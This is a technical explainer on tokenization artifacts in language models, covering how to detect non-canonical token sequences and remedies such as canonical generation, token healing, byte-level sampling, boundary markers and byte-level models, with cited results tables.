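A behavioural test gives the model two encodings of one string and compares the outputs. The experimenter has to supply token IDs directly, because text would always reach the model in its canonical encoding. At temperature 1.0, answers also vary between runs with identical IDs, so each encoding needs repeated runs. The effect of the encoding is then:

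excess disagreement = disagreement between the encodings − average disagreement within each encoding

Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question in 80 percent of runs with the canonical encoding and in all runs with the other encoding. Two canonical runs give different answers 32 percent of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), and two runs with the other encoding never do, so the average is 16 percent. A canonical run and a run with the other encoding give different answers 20 percent of the time, an excess of 4 percentage points over that average.

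Repeating only the canonical runs would have been misleading. Answers disagreed 20 percent of the time between encodings and 32 percent of the time between canonical runs, which might suggest that the encoding made no difference. When the runs are repeated under both encodings, the disagreement between encodings is expected to equal the average disagreement within them only if each answer is equally likely under both.

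Experimenters who can read the model's next-token probabilities can avoid sampling variation by comparing them directly. Repeated runs are still a worthwhile check on the equipment, because numerical differences can also change the probabilities slightly. When Dong and Qin measured training updates, repeating a batch with the same tokens gave a difference of exactly zero in all 17 runs they checked.

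An excess above zero may still be unimportant. Comparing it with the effect of rewording the question shows how large it is, much as Dong and Qin compared the effect of splitting tokens with that of changing the batch. Testing several alternative encodings also helps, because models are only partly invariant to how text is encoded, and a single odd split may have an unusual effect.

### When the interface returns only text

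Many commercial services don't return token IDs. From the text alone, a user can find missing spaces, added newlines and words that the model failed to replace, but can't tell whether the model wrote "unbelievable" as one token or three. Encoding the text and then running the round trip (decoding the tokens and encoding them again) doesn't show which tokens the model produced, because the tested sequence comes from the tokenizer and always passes.

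If the tokenizer is public, the user can encode the output and compare the number of tokens with the reported count. A difference suggests a non-canonical output, provided the reported count excludes hidden reasoning and end markers. Equal counts don't rule one out, because moving a token boundary leaves the count unchanged. Moved boundaries made up almost a quarter of the differences in Dong and Qin's audit. A split in one word can also cancel out a merge in another.

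A user without access to the tokenizer can send the same prompt repeatedly and look for identical outputs with different token counts, as Chatzi and colleagues did. If the count covers only the visible text, at least one of these outputs must be non-canonical, because a text has only one canonical encoding in a given place. The counts don't show which output is non-canonical or which word caused the difference.

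Token counts for carefully chosen inputs can reveal parts of a private tokenizer. *TokEval* used counts from Anthropic's interface to approximate the rule Claude's tokenizer uses to split text. It accepted a part of the rule only when two types of probe agreed and the result held for several Claude models. In this reconstruction, the tokenizer puts spaces, tabs and newlines in separate chunks. Such a reconstruction can help predict where a bracket or newline will change the encoding of the next word, but it can't recover the tokens the model wrote in a particular answer.

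If an interface also returns the text of each output token, a program can recover the token boundaries and use the procedure above. The program needs the tokens as bytes, since a token containing only part of a character has no readable text. The behavioural test is still impossible if the interface accepts only text, because the user can't choose the tokenization.

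## Remedies at decoding, in training and in the vocabulary

Besides detecting artifacts, developers who run a model themselves can restrict which tokens it may choose, keep its token IDs when storing its output, train it on several encodings, or change the vocabulary. Most of these remedies address only some artifacts, because non-canonical copies and context variants have different causes.

### Canonical generation

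The check that detects non-canonical sequences can also be used to prevent them. At each decoding step, a program masks every token that would make the sequence non-canonical. Vieira et al. and Chatzi et al. independently proposed this method, called canonical generation, within days of each other. Unlike the mask in the word-replacement experiment, this mask still lets a model copy a word in its canonical form.

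Canonical generation prevents detached spaces and resegmented words. It doesn't affect context variants, which are canonical already, so it could have changed at most 27.8 percent of Gemma 3's phantom edits.

Vieira and colleagues calculate how much the restriction improves a model's fit to real text. Let p(t) be the probability that the model produces the token sequence t, and let Z, the canonicality rate, be the probability that an output is canonical. Discarding all non-canonical outputs gives a new distribution g:

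g(t) = p(t) / Z if t is canonical, and 0 otherwise.

The usual measure of fit is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average number of extra bits needed to store real text with the model's probabilities instead of the true ones. A text with probability q takes −log₂ q bits. Encoded training text is always canonical, so every real text becomes 1/Z times as likely and takes log₂(1/Z) fewer bits. The divergence falls by the same amount:

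KL(true, p) − KL(true, g) = −log₂ Z

If half of a model's outputs are canonical, the restriction saves one bit per text. If 99 percent are, it saves about 0.014 bits.

In tests on three GPT-2 models and three Llama 3 models, the saving was between 0.8 and 2.0 bits per text. The texts took 160 to 370 bits on average, so the improvement was about 1 percent at most. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average fell from 161.5 to 160.1 bits on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. A saving of 1.4 bits means Z = 2^(−1.4), or about 0.38, so 62 percent of the model's outputs would contain a non-canonical split.

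That is far above the 0.2 percent that Chatzi and colleagues found when Llama rephrased English passages. But Z covers everything the model might write without a prompt, in any language or format. The fast canonicality test also makes mistakes with pre-tokenization, and Vieira and colleagues corrected these only partly with a list of exceptions. If the test still rejected some canonical sequences, the true rate would be higher than 38 percent.

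A program can sample from g exactly by generating complete outputs until one is canonical, which takes 1/Z attempts on average, or 2.6 at this rate. Masking tokens at each step takes less computation but changes the relative probabilities of canonical outputs. Suppose a model begins with A or B equally often, and half of the outputs that begin with A become non-canonical at the next token. Discarding those outputs leaves twice as many that begin with B as with A. With a mask at each step, A and B stay equally common, because the mask has no effect until after the first token is sampled.

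Vieira and colleagues prove that the step-by-step mask can't worsen the fit either, but its benefit depends on the text. For the Llama models, it saved at most 0.1 bits on the Penn Treebank but 2.3 to 2.6 bits on a set of Wikipedia articles, where it saved more than the exact method. The articles have unusual spacing, such as spaces before full stops, which probably creates more non-canonical splits for the mask to block.

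They also built the mask into two GPT-2 models and trained them further, so that the models no longer had to learn which splits to avoid. These models improved on ordinary models given the same training by at most 0.3 bits.

### The speed and quality of canonical generation

A simple mask has to test every vocabulary entry at every step. Chatzi and colleagues avoid this with the Gumbel-max trick. Their method adds a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and takes the token with the highest total. If the random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, this is equivalent to ordinary sampling. When the chosen token would break the canonical encoding, the method moves to the token with the next highest total.

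One test is usually enough, because models rarely produce non-canonical tokens. If 99 percent of the probability is on canonical tokens, the program needs fewer than 1.02 tests per step on average.

To measure the effect on quality, Chatzi and colleagues took German outputs that had become non-canonical. From the token where this happened, they generated new continuations with and without the restriction. Higher scores are better:

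| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary | Llama 3.1 8B, canonical | Qwen 2.5 7B, ordinary | Qwen 2.5 7B, canonical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Correcting typos | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Rephrasing | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

Canonical generation raised the time per token from 0.018–0.020 seconds to 0.018–0.023 seconds. The differences in quality are within or close to the margins of error, but canonical generation never scored higher and scored lower in six of the eight comparisons, so it may lower quality slightly. The effect would be smaller across all outputs, because only 6 percent of Llama's translations and 18 percent of Qwen's had become non-canonical. The average translation score would fall by about 0.001 for Llama and 0.004 for Qwen.

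Canonical generation can lower quality because the model can't replace tokens it has already written. Suppose the tokenizer has a single token for "unbelievable" and a model has just written "un". The model can no longer use the single token, and the mask will block either "bel" or "ievable", so the model has to write a different word, such as "unlikely". Canonical generation may therefore change the text, because it doesn't convert a non-canonical tokenization into the canonical one.

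The proof that the mask improves the fit also applies only to token sequences. Without the mask, a string's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all its encodings, while the mask keeps only the canonical one. Chatzi and colleagues point out that the masked distribution over strings may therefore be further from real text than the unmasked one. Vieira and colleagues warn that rare or unconventional spellings may lose the most probability, since models may spread it over more encodings.

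### Repairing the end of a prompt

Canonical generation doesn't help when a prompt ends inside a token, and it makes the problem worse if the program applies it to the prompt and output together. Adding a final space to the GPT-2 proverb prompt that ends at "of the blind, the" made "one" very unlikely. The mask would rule out "one" completely, because a lone space followed by the bare form "one" is non-canonical.

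Token healing, which the developers of the Guidance library popularized in 2023, corrects the prompt before the model generates text. It removes the prompt's last token and then requires the next token to begin with the removed text. In the proverb, it removes the space and requires a token that starts with a space. The token ␣one qualifies and has a probability of 98 percent after "the".

Healing also works when the space should be a separate token. Llama 3.1's tokenizer, for example, encodes the space in "Answer: 1" as its own token. That token begins with a space, so it remains available after healing.

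Removing only the prompt's last token isn't always enough. Llama 3.2's tokenizer splits the end of the prompt "natural language processin" into ␣process|in. If the program removes only "in", the model can finish the word with "ing", but ␣process|ing is non-canonical. The program has to remove both tokens before the model can choose the single token ␣processing.

The filter may also need to accept tokens that cover only part of the removed text. Qwen3's tokenizer encodes "Eigelb" as E|igel|b. If a prompt ends in "Ei", the filter has to accept "E" and then require a token that begins with "i". A filter that accepts only tokens beginning with "Ei" would exclude the correct encoding.

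Token healing adds little computation because it affects only the first token or two of the output. After that, the model generates as usual and can still write non-canonical sequences.

Byte-level sampling handles all these cases exactly. Hayase and colleagues' method tracks every canonical token sequence that covers the prompt, including those whose last token extends past the prompt's end. For each possible next byte, it adds up the probabilities of the sequences that continue with that byte. It then samples one byte and drops the sequences that don't match it.

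After "Hello", OLMo2-1B gives ␣world a probability of 3 percent. If all other continuations beginning with " wor" total 0.6 percent (an invented figure) and none has "l" next, the probability of "l" after "Hello wor" is 3 / 3.6, or 83 percent. But when the tokenizer encodes the prompt "Hello wor" separately from its continuation, the model gives "ld" only 0.05 percent.

The method works with existing models without any training, but the model may have to evaluate several candidate sequences instead of one, and the program needs the tokenizer's exact rules. Because the method counts only canonical sequences, it also prevents the splits that canonical generation blocks.

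### Keeping the sampled token IDs

If a trainer uses the token IDs the model generated instead of encoding the output text again, it evaluates exactly those tokens. This doesn't change the model or its tokenizer, so the outputs can still contain non-canonical splits.

*ProRL Agent*, NVIDIA's training system for agents, sends the prompt to the model as token IDs and receives token IDs and log-probabilities back. In later turns, it reuses the original IDs of earlier replies in the new prompt and encodes only new text, such as a tool's output, so the earlier replies keep the exact tokens the model generated.

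This requires a program that works with token IDs, but many agents communicate with models only through a text interface, and some are closed-source. *Polar*, NVIDIA's successor to ProRL Agent, places a proxy between the agent and the model. The proxy passes text to the agent in the expected format and records the prompt's IDs, the sampled IDs and their log-probabilities.

A coding agent may call the model hundreds of times for one task. Polar can store each call as a separate training record or merge calls that continue the same conversation. It merges two calls only if the later prompt begins with exactly the same tokens as the earlier one. A merged record contains the token IDs the model sampled for each reply. The text between replies comes from the later prompts, and a mask excludes it from training.

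In one comparison, merging reduced training updates from 1,185 to 218 and the time from 189.5 to 35.2 minutes. But it reintroduces a small mismatch. Because the agent returns text, the model reads its first reply in re-encoded form before it writes the second. In the merged record, the second reply follows the first reply's original tokens, which may differ from those the model read. Separate records and ProRL Agent's method both avoid this mismatch.

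RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a training system with a "session server" between the agent and the model. The server stores the conversation, controls its tokenization and preserves the exact token IDs that the model produced. RadixArk used the system to train GLM-5.2, a 744-billion-parameter model, on command-line coding tasks.

There is little evidence of how much keeping the token IDs improves training. ProRL Agent's developers tested several components by removing them one at a time but did not test this one, and Polar's faster training came from merging records. Re-encoding did little measurable harm in Dong and Qin's tests, so the best argument for keeping the IDs is that it takes little extra work. The program that runs the model already has them, and storing them removes a possible error that would be hard to notice later.

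Canonical generation would also prevent most re-encoding differences, because canonical outputs normally re-encode to the same IDs. But it changes what the model can write, and it doesn't help when a chat template deletes reasoning or rewrites a tool call. A system that keeps the original IDs can also preserve the reasoning and the original tool call.

### Training on several encodings

Developers can also make models less sensitive to the choice of encoding by training them on several encodings of the same text. The idea comes from machine translation, where Taku Kudo, in *Subword Regularization* (2018), trained models on encodings sampled according to Unigram's probabilities. Translations improved, especially when there was little training data or the test text came from a different field than the training text.

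Ivan Provilkov, Dmitrii Emelianenko and Elena Voita adapted the method to byte-pair encoding in *BPE-Dropout* (2020). During training, the tokenizer randomly skips some merges. With the five made-up rules from the first section, it normally encodes "Thing" as T|hing. If it skips the merge of "h" and "ing", the next rule can join "T" and "h", which gives Th|ing. After training, the tokenizer applies every merge. Translation scores rose by up to 2.3 points on BLEU, a 100-point scale that measures overlap with a human translation.

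*StochasTok* (2025), by Anya Sims and colleagues, applies a simpler version to large language models. It encodes the text normally, then splits randomly chosen tokens, each into two smaller ones from the vocabulary. Models trained this way did better at tasks such as counting letters and finding parts of words, and the method also worked when an existing model was trained further with it.

Steger and colleagues (2026) aimed to make models robust to other encodings. Ghosh and Jyothi report that training on randomly sampled encodings made their models more robust to both random encodings and encodings chosen by an attacker. Sampling all encodings with equal probability gave more robustness and preserved performance on canonical text.

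Ghosh and Jyothi tested the approach on a finished model by training a small set of added parameters on 1,116 English science questions. Some versions of the training set repeated each question up to 30 times, either always in its canonical encoding or in a mixture of encodings. The best mixture had one canonical and one character-level encoding in every ten copies. The other eight ranged from about the canonical length to three times as long. The average accuracy on science questions in all the tested languages was:

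| Training | Canonical prompts | Random encodings | Character-level encodings | Relative loss with random encodings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 71.8% | 66.0% | 8.5% |
| 30 canonical copies | 81.2% | 73.7% | 67.9% | 9.4% |
| 30 copies in mixed encodings | 81.8% | 74.8% | 69.2% | 8.6% |

The table gives only weak support for Ghosh and Jyothi's claim that this is an effective remedy for sensitivity to encoding. Accuracy with random encodings rose by 3.0 points, but repeating the canonical encoding also raised it by 1.9, so the mixture added 1.1 points. The relative loss was no smaller than before training, so the model became better at the questions but no less sensitive to how they were encoded.

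They also describe the gain from ten canonical copies as evidence that showing a model several encodings helps. But those ten copies all had the same encoding, so the gain must have come from the additional training. The better comparison, between canonical and mixed training with the same number of copies, favours the mixture only slightly.

Steger and colleagues' results suggest that more extensive training may have a larger effect. It might also help with prompts that end inside a token. For example, if the training text sometimes splits "processing" as ␣process|in|g, then ␣process|in no longer rules out "g" as the next token.

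But a model that learns to predict non-canonical tokens will probably also generate them more often. Developers could avoid this by varying only the encoding of the prompts, or by combining the training with canonical generation, so that the model can process several encodings of a text but generates only canonical tokens.

### Boundary markers in the vocabulary

None of these methods changes the main cause of phantom edits, which is that many words have both a space-prefixed and a bare form. Land and Meister remove this duplication with an explicit marker for the edge of a word, written • here. The encoder follows three steps:

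1. It puts a marker on both sides of every word. Punctuation marks and numbers get a marker only on a side next to a space.
2. It deletes every single space that stands between two markers.
3. It splits the text into chunks, keeping each marker with the word, number or punctuation mark it belongs to.

Here are both methods applied to the sentence *Sing together, "together" now.*

- Usual method: Sing | ␣together | , | ␣" | together | " | ␣now | .
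- After step 1: •Sing•␣•together•,•␣•"•together•"•␣•now•.
- After steps 2 and 3: •Sing• | •together• | ,• | •" | •together• | "• | •now• | .

The usual method encodes "together" with a space in one place and without one in the other. Adding markers turns both occurrences into •together•, so they get the same token IDs. To decode the text, the program replaces each pair of neighbouring markers with a space and deletes the remaining single markers.

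In the word-replacement experiment, "February" would be encoded as •February• with or without brackets, and "However" would have the same token IDs after a newline, so a script that compared IDs would no longer report such copies as changed. The markers can't fix a real mistake in the text, such as a missing space.

Closing markers also help with word probabilities, because •car• is complete and can't be the beginning of "carpet".

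Land and Meister also tested codes for capital letters, so that "Sing" becomes a code followed by •sing•. In English, the share of entries that differed from another only by capitalization fell from 37.4 to 33.6 percent. Some duplicates remained because common capitalized words could still get their own entries.

How many more tokens a text needs depends on where the markers go. If only words have markers, the spaces next to punctuation remain, and the example sentence has ten chunks instead of eight. Across six languages, this version averaged about 9 percent fewer characters per token. When punctuation and numbers also had markers and capitals had codes, the average was within 1 percent of the usual method, though Korean had about 2 percent fewer characters per token.

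To find out whether models benefit, Land and Meister trained small models with 298 million parameters. They measured how many bits a model needs to predict each byte of text, so lower values are better. With byte-pair encoding, the results and the changes from the usual method were:

| Method | English | Russian | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 0.8853 | 0.5503 | 0.8543 |
| Markers on words | −0.0085 | −0.0071 | +0.0003 |
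| Markers on words, punctuation and numbers | −0.0053 | −0.0068 | +0.0003 |
| The same with codes for capitals | −0.0060 | −0.0081 | +0.0003 |

The English and Russian improvements are statistically significant but small, between 0.6 and 1.5 percent. The Korean changes aren't significant. In English, the model predicted text best with markers on words alone, even though each token covered less text and the model trained on about 9 percent less text.

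The improvement may come from removing duplicates or from showing the model where a word begins and ends, since the markers do both. Land and Meister say they haven't separated the two effects. Whether larger models benefit is also unknown.

Part of a word, such as "ing", may still occur up to four times in the vocabulary, with a marker on the left, on the right, on both sides or on neither. As with the usual method, some of these duplicates may be useful.

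Markers don't stop a model from writing non-canonical sequences either. Even if the vocabulary has a single token for •together•, the model can still write •to|gether•. Prompts that end in a space also remain a problem. The encoder deletes a space between two words, but the last space in "the␣" has no marker after it, so the encoder keeps it as a separate token.

A new vocabulary also requires a new model, or at least extensive retraining, which may be why earlier proposals of this kind have seen little use. But Anthropic may already use similar markers. Land and Meister based their scheme on attempts to reconstruct the tokenizer of its Claude models, though their scheme differs from that tokenizer.

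Ayoobi and colleagues propose a smaller change, a special start-of-sentence token. It could stand in for the missing space before a sentence's first word, much like the dummy space that AI21's tokenizer adds to each line. "However" could then have the same token at the start of a sentence as in the middle. But the start-of-sentence token wouldn't help after a bracket or quotation mark inside a sentence, where the word-replacement experiment probably produced most of its changed IDs. Boundary markers cover all these places and, unlike the start-of-sentence token, have been used in an experiment.

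### Models that read bytes

A model can avoid the whole problem by reading and writing single bytes. Each byte has one ID and no vocabulary entry combines several bytes, so every string has exactly one encoding. "February" has the same eight IDs after a space, a bracket or a newline, and a prompt can end after any letter without splitting a token.

A drawback of byte-level models is that they process longer sequences. Land and Meister's ordinary English tokenizer averaged about 4.5 characters per token, so a simple byte-level model would need about 4.5 times as many steps for the same text.

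Newer designs reduce this computation by grouping bytes inside the model. In *Byte Latent Transformer* (2024), Artidoro Pagnoni and colleagues use a small model to estimate how hard the next byte is to predict. A new group starts where prediction is difficult, and the large model runs once per group instead of once per byte. Byte Latent Transformer models with up to 8 billion parameters matched token-based Llama 3 models trained with the same amount of computation.

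Developers may not have to train byte-level models from scratch. *Bolmo* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, converted existing token-based models into byte-level ones using less than 1 percent of a typical training budget. The converted models did better than the originals on tasks involving letters and nearly as well on most others.

Even so, token-based models remain the norm in 2026. GLM-5.2, the model in RadixArk's tests, is one example. Developers build systems that preserve token IDs because they expect to keep using tokens. Byte-level sampling gives these models some of the same advantages without a change of architecture.

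### Which remedy removes which artifact

In the table, "context variants" covers most whitespace-boundary shifts and newline substitutions, and "resegmented words" covers the five kinds of change inside a word.

| Remedy | Context variants | Detached spaces | Resegmented words | Prompts that end inside a token | Changed IDs after re-encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical generation | No effect | Prevents | Prevents | Can worsen | Prevents most |
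| Token healing | No effect | Only at the end of the prompt | Only at the end of the prompt | Corrects most | No effect |
| Byte-level sampling | No effect | Prevents | Prevents | Corrects | Prevents most |
| Keeping the sampled IDs | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Prevents |
| Training on several encodings | No effect | May reduce the harm | May reduce the harm | May help, untested | No effect |
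| Boundary markers | Prevents | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Start-of-sentence token | Could prevent at sentence starts | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Byte-level model | Prevents | Prevents | Prevents | Prevents | Prevents |
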